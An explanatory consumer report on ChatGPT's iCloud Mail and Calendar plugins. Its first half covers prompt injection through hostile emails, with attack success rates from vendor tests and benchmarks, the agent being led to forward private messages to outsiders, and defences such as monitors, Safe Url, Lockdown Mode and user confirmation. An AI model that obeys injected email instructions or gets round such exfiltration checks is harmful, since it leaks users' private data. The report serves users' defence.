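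No attack through the iCloud plugins appears to have been reported by early December 2026. Press coverage, such as Campbell's article, has mostly been about the launch. The lack of reports is only mildly reassuring, because the plugins had been out for less than six weeks. Radware published each of its findings at least three months after reporting it to OpenAI, so researchers could already have found a flaw in the plugins and not yet made it public.

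### How often attacks succeed

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model in September, provides the most relevant recent figures. In OpenAI's internal test of indirect attacks, which are hidden in material from third parties, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, resisted 96.23%.

The system card also includes a test by Gray Swan, an outside company, with 1,810 attacks on models that were writing code, operating a computer or using tools. With safeguards on, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts against Astra would succeed was 8.5%. That is about 0.6% per attempt if the attempts are independent, and more if some scenarios are much easier to attack than others.

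Two research benchmarks found higher rates. *LivePI* (2026) tried 50 email attacks on each of five models. One of its test goals, making the agent forward a summary of private messages to an outsider, closely matches the danger for iCloud users. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a wider range of attacks and models, including several older ones, with no added defences. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February 2026 figures for repeated attempts against its model Claude Opus 4.6 when operating a computer.

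| Test | What the figure measures | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal test, GPT-6 Astra | Average per attempt | 0.21% |
| OpenAI's internal test, GPT-5.6 Sol | Average per attempt | 3.77% |
| Gray Swan, GPT-6 Astra | At least one success in 15 attempts, safeguards on | 8.5% |
| Gray Swan, GPT-5.6 Sol | At least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| LivePI, five models | 50 email attacks per model | 2% to 20% |
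| INFUSE, average of its models | All attack runs, no added defences | 19.6% |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | One attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | At least one success in 200 attempts, no safeguards | 78.6% |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | At least one success in 200 attempts, safeguards on | 57.1% |

These results cannot be ranked because the attacks, tasks and definitions of success differ. INFUSE's figure drops from 19.6% to 15.4% when fixed rules, rather than an AI judge, decide what counts as a success. LivePI's samples are also small, so its lowest result, 2%, represents a single successful email.

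A skilled attacker would probably succeed more often than the 0.21% OpenAI reported. OpenAI trained Astra to resist an automated attacker called GPT-Red, and its internal test uses GPT-Red too. Gray Swan's attacks are a more independent check, but they come from competitions held before Astra's release, so nobody had tailored them to Astra.

None of these tests used the iCloud plugins. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that OpenAI's percentages measure success in its test environments, not the probability of a real breach. A person's risk depends on how many attacks reach them and what ChatGPT can do in the conversation.

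#### What a low rate means for a mailbox

Even if each hostile email has a low chance of misdirecting ChatGPT, the chance that at least one succeeds grows as ChatGPT reads more of them. If each email succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n emails succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Success rate per email | 1 hostile email | 10 hostile emails | 100 hostile emails |
|---|---|---|---|
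| 0.21% (Astra in OpenAI's test) | 0.21% | 2.1% | 19% |
| 2% (lowest email result in LivePI) | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 3.77% (Sol in OpenAI's test) | 3.8% | 32% | 98% |

This count includes only emails that contain a prompt injection and that ChatGPT reads. Ines may receive 5,000 messages a year, but newsletters and receipts don't count, and neither does an attack that sits unopened in Junk. Most private users probably receive very few of these attacks today, so the last column is a pessimistic case.

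The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, which usually makes the result too high. If attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 were independent, a 17.8% success rate per attempt would give an attacker a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 attempts. The measured rate was 78.6% after 200 attempts, so some attacks evidently keep failing however often the attacker repeats them. But an attacker who learns from each failure could do better than the formula predicts.

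Even a low success rate can mean many successful attacks, because email costs almost nothing to send. If a criminal sent one hostile email to a million people and ChatGPT read it in every mailbox, a success rate of 0.21% would mean about 2,100 successful attacks. In practice, the same email might work on many accounts or hardly any, and OpenAI could start blocking the email once it noticed the pattern.

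### The defences and their limits

OpenAI combines several defences, since each of them misses some attacks.

#### Training the model

OpenAI rewards GPT-Red for finding prompt injections that work, then trains its released models to resist them. OpenAI says this made GPT-5.6 highly resistant to GPT-Red's attacks, and it continued the method with Astra. The training requires no effort from users, and OpenAI says most attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses to follow them.

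However, a new kind of attack may succeed because the model was not trained on anything like it. Training can also make a model reject legitimate requests. If ChatGPT ignored every request in an email, it could not help Ines confirm her appointment when the clinic asks her to.

#### Filters and monitors

A filter checks incoming text for prompt injections before the model acts on it. OpenAI is sceptical of relying on such a filter, because recognising a well-written attack can be as hard as recognising a lie, and the filter often lacks the context to judge it. An email asking for an employee's address might be an attempt to steal data or a normal request from the personnel department.

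OpenAI runs automated monitors as an additional defense. Their main advantage is that the company can update them quickly when it discovers a new attack. They are likely to miss attacks that nobody has seen yet, and a stricter monitor would probably block more harmless email.

#### Limits on what ChatGPT can do

Another approach is to limit the damage an attack can do, on the assumption that some attacks will fool the model. OpenAI compares the model to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. A dishonest customer may deceive the worker, but the company's software can still cap the refund.

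ChatGPT has a safeguard called Safe Url, which is meant to detect when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party, for example through a link. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and looks for another way to do the task. This can interrupt legitimate work. The safeguard also has to cover every way data could leave, and Radware's second finding showed how an attacker can get around a fix that covers only some of them. OpenAI describes Safe Url in connection with links, searches and web pages, so it may not check an email that ChatGPT sends through iCloud.

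Lockdown Mode is a much stricter option that limits web browsing to cached pages and disables deep research and agent mode, according to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*. On personal accounts, it also blocks live access to outside services and write actions in apps when they conflict with its protections. That could make the iCloud plugins partly or completely unusable, though OpenAI does not mention them.

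Lockdown Mode is designed to stop data from leaving, but a hostile email could still distort ChatGPT's answer. OpenAI also warns that data could leak through apps that remain enabled, and the mode does not affect network access in Codex. Willison thought it looked "really good" when it reached personal accounts in June 2026. Lockdown Mode suits people with very sensitive information, but someone who installed the iCloud plugins for convenience may find it blocks the features they wanted.

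#### Asking the user

If ChatGPT asks before sending an email, an attack has to get past the user as well as the model. This last check helps users who read the approval card, but many people approve such prompts without reading them. It also doesn't protect against actions ChatGPT takes without asking, or against a misleading summary.

The model also has to recognise when to ask for approval. OpenAI tested this on workplace tasks with confusing instructions and complicated permissions, both with and without a confirmation policy that tells the model when to ask. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of harmful outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0%. Astra's rate was already much lower and fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, while its rate of data leaks was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. These tasks were designed to cause mistakes and did not focus on hostile emails, so the results are only indirect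 evidence about prompt injection.

#### Keeping trusted and untrusted text apart

A more fundamental solution is to keep untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. For Ines's appointment, one model could read only her request and plan the steps: find the clinic's latest email, get the new time from it and move the event. A second model, without access to tools, would read the email and return only a date and time. Ordinary software would check the format and pass the result on.

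An instruction in the email to forward her mail would then have no effect, because forwarding is not in the plan and the date field can hold only a date. But the email could still supply a false date. The design also works poorly for requests such as "do whatever the clinic needs", where the plan depends on the email itself. OpenAI has not said that the iCloud plugins work this way.

#### The risk that remains

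OpenAI does not claim to have solved the problem. In its guidance for workspace administrators, it lists testing, monitoring, access controls and other safeguards, but says they "do not eliminate third-party or prompt-injection risk". In a December 2025 blog post quoted by Fortune (2025), the company compared prompt injection to scams and said it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Astra's later results are a large improvement but are consistent with that prediction.

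### What a user can do

The easiest precaution is to make narrow requests. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* warns against broad instructions such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", which make it easier for hostile text to mislead the model. Ines would be safer asking for the latest message from Clínica Sol. ChatGPT would probably open fewer emails from strangers, and she would more easily notice an action she hadn't requested.

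Keeping fewer plugins connected also reduces the risk. Someone who only wants help with appointments can leave the Mail plugin uninstalled, and someone who rarely uses it can disconnect it between tasks. The same applies to other plugins, particularly those that can send messages or publish something.

People who connect their mail can choose "Allow read actions" and read each approval card before accepting it. It is also worth opening the original message before acting on a summary that mentions a payment, a password or a new phone number.

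If ChatGPT proposes something strange, such as sending Ines's contacts to an unknown address, she should refuse and start a new chat, because the hostile text may still influence the old one. She should not ask ChatGPT to open that email again. If she wants its opinion on a suspicious message, she can paste the text into an "Unpersonalized" temporary chat, which cannot use plugins.

If she thinks an attack has already succeeded, she should disconnect the plugin first. She can then check her Sent folder, her recent calendar changes and what ChatGPT has saved in Memory. An empty Sent folder would not rule out a leak, since the data could have left through a link or a web search.

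People who handle especially sensitive information, such as journalists or lawyers, can turn on Lockdown Mode under Settings > Security > Advanced security, if their account offers it. They can turn it off for a single chat when they need a blocked feature, but they most need the protection in chats that read their email.

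## How iCloud access compares with Gmail, Outlook and Apple Messages

ChatGPT can do more with Gmail and Outlook than with iCloud. A new Gmail message can start a task automatically, and ChatGPT can edit Outlook contacts, but OpenAI offers neither feature for iCloud. Unlike the other three, Apple Messages is available to ChatGPT only through a Mac.

The table is current as of early December 2026 and is based mainly on OpenAI's help pages and release notes. Workspace administrators can switch off many of these features.

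| | iCloud | Gmail and Google Calendar | Outlook | Apple Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | App-specific password | OAuth, on Google's page | OAuth, on Microsoft's page | No separate sign-in, but several Mac permissions |
| Mail or messages | Search, read, draft, send | Search, read, draft, send | Search, read, draft, send | Search, read, draft, send |
| Calendar | Find, create and change events | Check availability, create and change events | Find events, check availability, and change or delete events on supported shared calendars | None |
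| Contacts | Look up only | Separate Google Contacts plugin | Look up, create, change and delete | Contact names |
| Several accounts at once | Unknown | Yes | Where supported | Unknown |
| Tasks triggered by new mail or messages | Not listed | Yes, for Gmail | Not listed | Not listed |
| Platforms | Web, desktop, iOS | Web, desktop, iOS, Android | Unknown | Desktop app on Apple silicon Macs |

### What ChatGPT can do with Google and Microsoft accounts

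Outlook has the longest list of documented actions. OpenAI's *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT can retrieve attachments from the user's own mailbox, suggest meeting times and answer invitations on supported shared calendars. OpenAI mentions none of these for iCloud, but it covers Outlook in a long article and iCloud in two short paragraphs, so the iCloud plugins may have unlisted abilities.

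A work Outlook account can be harder to connect than a personal iCloud account. Some actions need permissions that only the organisation's Microsoft administrator can grant, and a ChatGPT administrator may then have to enable those actions separately.

Sources conflict on whether ChatGPT can delete Gmail messages. Timms (2026), in *How to Connect Gmail to ChatGPT*, says that ChatGPT can send a reply once the user approves it, but cannot delete or file messages. San José State's list of blocked Gmail features suggests that it can delete them. OpenAI requests far more than read access to Gmail and Google Calendar (Notebookcheck, 2026), but this doesn't settle the question because it may not use all of that access.

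Timms, whose company publishes the guide to promote its own email software, also says the Gmail connection is a feature of paid plans. If that is still correct, free users can connect iCloud but not Gmail.

ChatGPT can use several plugins in one conversation. OpenAI gives a sample prompt for finding an email in Gmail, checking Google Calendar and suggesting a meeting time. The two iCloud plugins should work together the same way. Ines could also combine providers, for example by asking ChatGPT to check an invitation in iCloud Mail against her Google work calendar.

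### Connecting several accounts

OpenAI first let users connect several accounts for Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Contacts. Mendes explains in *ChatGPT and Codex now support multiple Gmail and Google Calendar accounts* that the user opens the settings of a connected plugin, adds a second or third account and approves it with Google. On 17 September 2026, OpenAI extended the feature to other plugins but did not list them.

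The iCloud plugins came out 40 days later, and OpenAI has not said whether they support more than one account. Users can check by opening the plugin in ChatGPT's settings and looking for "Connect another account". A second Apple Account would need its own app-specific password.

Someone with two iCloud accounts could connect each one to a separate ChatGPT account. Since late October, the phone apps have let people stay signed in to two ChatGPT accounts and switch between them. But each account keeps its own chats and settings, so ChatGPT could not compare the two calendars in one conversation.

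When a plugin supports several accounts, naming the right one in the request helps. OpenAI recommends this if ChatGPT uses the wrong account. This matters most when sending email, since a private message could otherwise go out from a work address.

### Tasks that start when new mail arrives

A Gmail user can set up ChatGPT tasks that run automatically when new mail arrives. If Ines used Gmail, she could set up a task to summarise each new message from Clínica Sol and draft a reply. ChatGPT can limit such a task to a particular sender or subject.

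These tasks run in Work and require Plus or a higher plan. OpenAI says a user's triggered tasks can together run up to 30 times an hour and 720 times a day. That is enough for most private mailboxes, though ChatGPT may group several events together.

OpenAI announced on 29 September that supported plugins can start automations when something happens in a connected app. By early December it had not added iCloud to the supported triggers, though it may do so later. Its main help page on connected apps, which it updated to cover the iCloud plugins, still lists only Gmail, Slack and GitHub for these triggers.

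The omission may have a technical cause. OpenAI's triggers use webhooks, notices that one company's server sends to another when something happens. IMAP, the protocol ChatGPT very probably uses for iCloud Mail, has no webhooks, so a program has to keep a connection open or check the mailbox repeatedly to detect new mail. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Microsoft offers such notices for Outlook and OpenAI doesn't list Outlook as a trigger either.

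The closest substitute would be a scheduled task that checks iCloud Mail every hour, though OpenAI does not confirm that scheduled tasks can use the plugin. The average delay before ChatGPT found a new email would be half an hour. On the free plan, a task can run only once a day. Each check may also count towards the user's plan limits, even when there is no new mail.

Ines could also forward her iCloud mail to a Gmail account and set the trigger there. That would give Google a copy of her mail, and ChatGPT's replies would come from her Gmail address.

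The lack of triggers has one advantage, since a triggered task may read a hostile email moments after it arrives, before the user has seen it.

### How the Apple Messages plugin works

The Apple Messages plugin controls the Messages app on the user's Mac, whereas the iCloud plugins connect to Apple's servers. OpenAI told Sataua (2026, *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts*) that the Messages plugin uses existing macOS features rather than a new connection that Apple built for ChatGPT.

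The user has to grant ChatGPT three permissions for Apple Messages. Full Disk Access lets an app read protected files, presumably including the stored message history. AppleScript and Accessibility let one program control another, and tbreak reports that ChatGPT uses them to operate Messages.

The plugin requires a Mac with Apple silicon, the processors Apple began using in its computers in late 2020. It runs in Work and Codex but not in ordinary chats. Installing it on a Mac doesn't make it available on the web or on a phone (Thurrott, 2026).

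#### What each plugin can reach

The Messages plugin can read end-to-end encrypted conversations because the Mac has already decrypted them. Apple's servers could not provide those messages in readable form through a mail or calendar connection. But the plugin can find only messages stored on that Mac, and presumably only while the Mac is on.

The iCloud plugins do not depend on any particular device. Ines could ask ChatGPT about her calendar from a Windows computer at work while her Mac at home is off. But the plugins cannot find mail that she has moved from iCloud to a folder stored only on her Mac.

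Like an app-specific password, Full Disk Access gives ChatGPT more access than the task needs. It covers Messages and other apps' data, including mail that Apple's Mail app has stored on the Mac. OpenAI says the plugin reads only Messages, but that limit comes from OpenAI's software, not from the permission.

#### What "local" means

OpenAI says the Messages plugin runs locally by default. Thurrott took this to mean that ChatGPT does not send private messages to OpenAI's servers. OpenAI made a narrower claim to Sataua, saying that the desktop app stores conversations on the Mac by default and that the plugin does not upload or index the whole message history.

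ChatGPT's main AI models run on OpenAI's servers, so the messages it reads for a request almost certainly go there for processing. They differ from iCloud mail mainly in what OpenAI stores afterwards. If the user chooses to keep a conversation in the cloud, the messages in it follow the same retention rules as the rest of the chat, and ChatGPT may also use them for Memory.

#### Approval before sending

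ChatGPT asks before it sends a text, unless the user has chosen otherwise. According to iClarified (2026), the user can allow one message or choose "Always allow sending to this chat", which covers only that conversation. This option is narrower than the general "Always allow" button for connected apps. A similar one for iCloud Mail would let Ines approve all replies to her dental clinic without approving email to strangers.

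### Support in Work, Codex and Dots

The iCloud plugins very probably run in Work and probably in Codex, but there is less evidence that they run in Dots. As of early December, no published test or statement from OpenAI appears to have answered the question Hall raised on launch day. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — 更新紀錄* (2026), the Chinese edition of its release notes, lists no change to the iCloud plugins in November.

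| Part of ChatGPT | Can it use the iCloud plugins? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Yes | OpenAI announced them for ChatGPT without restricting them to another mode |
| Work | Very probably | OpenAI describes plugins in general as connecting Work to outside services |
| Codex | Probably | Other mail and calendar plugins work there |
| Dots | Unknown, but plausible | Dots can use plugins, but OpenAI does not say which ones |

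OpenAI said that the Messages plugin works only in Work and Codex. If the iCloud plugins had a similar restriction, OpenAI would probably have mentioned it. But this is an inference, and a feature can also fail in one part of ChatGPT without OpenAI intending it.

The best evidence that dots can use the iCloud plugins is indirect and doesn't settle the question. The day after the iCloud launch, OpenAI began letting some users text their dot, and explained that a dot reached by text has the same plugins as in the ChatGPT app. Each dot also has its own computer in the cloud, so a plugin that connects to Apple's servers should suit it better than one that needs the user's Mac.

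Texting a dot is also separate from the Messages plugin. The dot can exchange texts with its owner, but OpenAI says this does not give it access to the owner's other conversations.

Users can test the connection by typing @ in Work or Codex, selecting iCloud Calendar and asking about an event they know is there. They can also ask a dot the same question. A calendar is a better first test than a mailbox because it usually contains less sensitive information.

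### Apple and OpenAI

Apple and OpenAI work together on one product while opposing each other in court. Apple added ChatGPT to Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in December 2024. According to Apple's *Turn on ChatGPT on Mac*, ChatGPT is still an optional extension in macOS 27, and users set it up in the Siri settings.

The extension lets Apple's software pass a person's request to ChatGPT, while the iCloud plugins let someone using ChatGPT fetch data from Apple. Turning on the extension therefore does not connect ChatGPT to an iCloud mailbox, and turning it off does not disconnect the plugins.

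#### The trade secrets lawsuit

Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026. Law360's *Apple Sues OpenAI Over Alleged Trade Secret Theft* reports that the other defendants are two former Apple employees and io Products, a hardware company that OpenAI had bought. Apple accuses all the defendants of taking confidential information to speed up OpenAI's work on consumer devices. OpenAI denies this and has asked the court to dismiss the case.

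At a hearing on 14 October, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction that would bar OpenAI from using the disputed information. But he called Apple's request to inspect all the relevant devices and data stores a "huge ask", according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026).

OpenAI made its own accusation that day, saying that a former employee who had returned to Apple had sent more than a hundred confidential OpenAI files to personal accounts. Apple replied that it had found no evidence for the claim.

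*OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets* (Levytam, 2026) reported that OpenAI had agreed not to use the disputed secrets and to copy the contents of 14 employees' devices for examination. Two weeks later, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026), the judge ordered OpenAI to give Apple more information about its recruitment and its employees' devices.

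AppleInsider's *Blatant theft of Apple's trade secrets by OpenAI detailed in latest suit* (2026) describes a new Apple filing on how and when the alleged thefts took place. The headline presents Apple's allegations as proven, but the case was still undecided at the end of November.

The lawsuit concerns hardware, not access to iCloud, so a win for Apple would not in itself stop the plugins. The lawsuit may still affect them indirectly, because Apple has less reason to offer OpenAI its newer sign-in method while the two companies are in court. However, Apple could have kept ChatGPT out of the pilot for other reasons.

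### What Apple could do about the plugins

Apple does not appear to have commented publicly on the iCloud plugins. It did not immediately respond when Sataua asked about the Messages plugin and possible new safeguards. MacRumors could not establish whether Apple was involved in developing that plugin. There is no sign that Apple has tried to block either connection.

Apple has several technical options:

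- It could refuse connections from OpenAI's servers. This would affect ChatGPT without disrupting other mail programs, provided Apple could reliably identify those servers.
- It could retire app-specific passwords and accept only apps that it has approved for OAuth. This would give Apple direct control over ChatGPT's access, but would also affect every other program that still uses the passwords.
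- It could tighten the Mac permissions that the Messages plugin needs. This would not affect the iCloud plugins.

Apple also has some contractual power because OpenAI distributes ChatGPT's iPhone app through the App Store, which requires OpenAI to accept Apple's developer terms and submit the app for review. Apple could, for example, object to how the app handles iCloud passwords, but that would not directly stop people from using the plugins on the web. The full terms of the ChatGPT partnership are not public, so it is unclear whether they restrict other uses of Apple customers' data.

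Apple seems unlikely to block access suddenly, because that would anger customers who chose to connect their own accounts, and Apple has long let outside programs open iCloud mail and calendars. A gradual move to OAuth is more plausible, since Apple already recommends it for supported apps. If Apple accepted ChatGPT as a supported app, users would then have to reconnect through Apple's approval page.

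### Siri and rival assistants

Siri, Apple's assistant, does not need an app-specific password because it is part of the device's operating system. It has long been able to check and create calendar events and send email through Apple's apps. It can also work with a Google calendar the user added to Apple's Calendar app, but the iCloud Calendar plugin cannot access that calendar.

In June 2024, Apple announced a more capable Siri that would draw on a person's mail, messages and calendar to answer questions. It postponed that version in March 2025. Apple now offers Siri AI as a beta. Its instructions for macOS 27 explain how to use the ChatGPT extension with Siri AI, but not what Siri AI can do with mail and calendars, so it is unclear how closely Siri AI matches the plugins.

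Other companies can connect their assistants to iCloud the way OpenAI does, because app-specific passwords do not require Apple's approval. Unofficial tools already do this, including the mail and calendar integrations on Glama and the read-only connector whose developer wants to join Apple's OAuth pilot. It is unclear whether Google or Anthropic offers an official equivalent for its own assistant.

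People who use an unofficial tool have to trust its developer as well as the company behind the assistant. A tool that runs on the user's computer may keep the password there, while an online service may store it on its servers.
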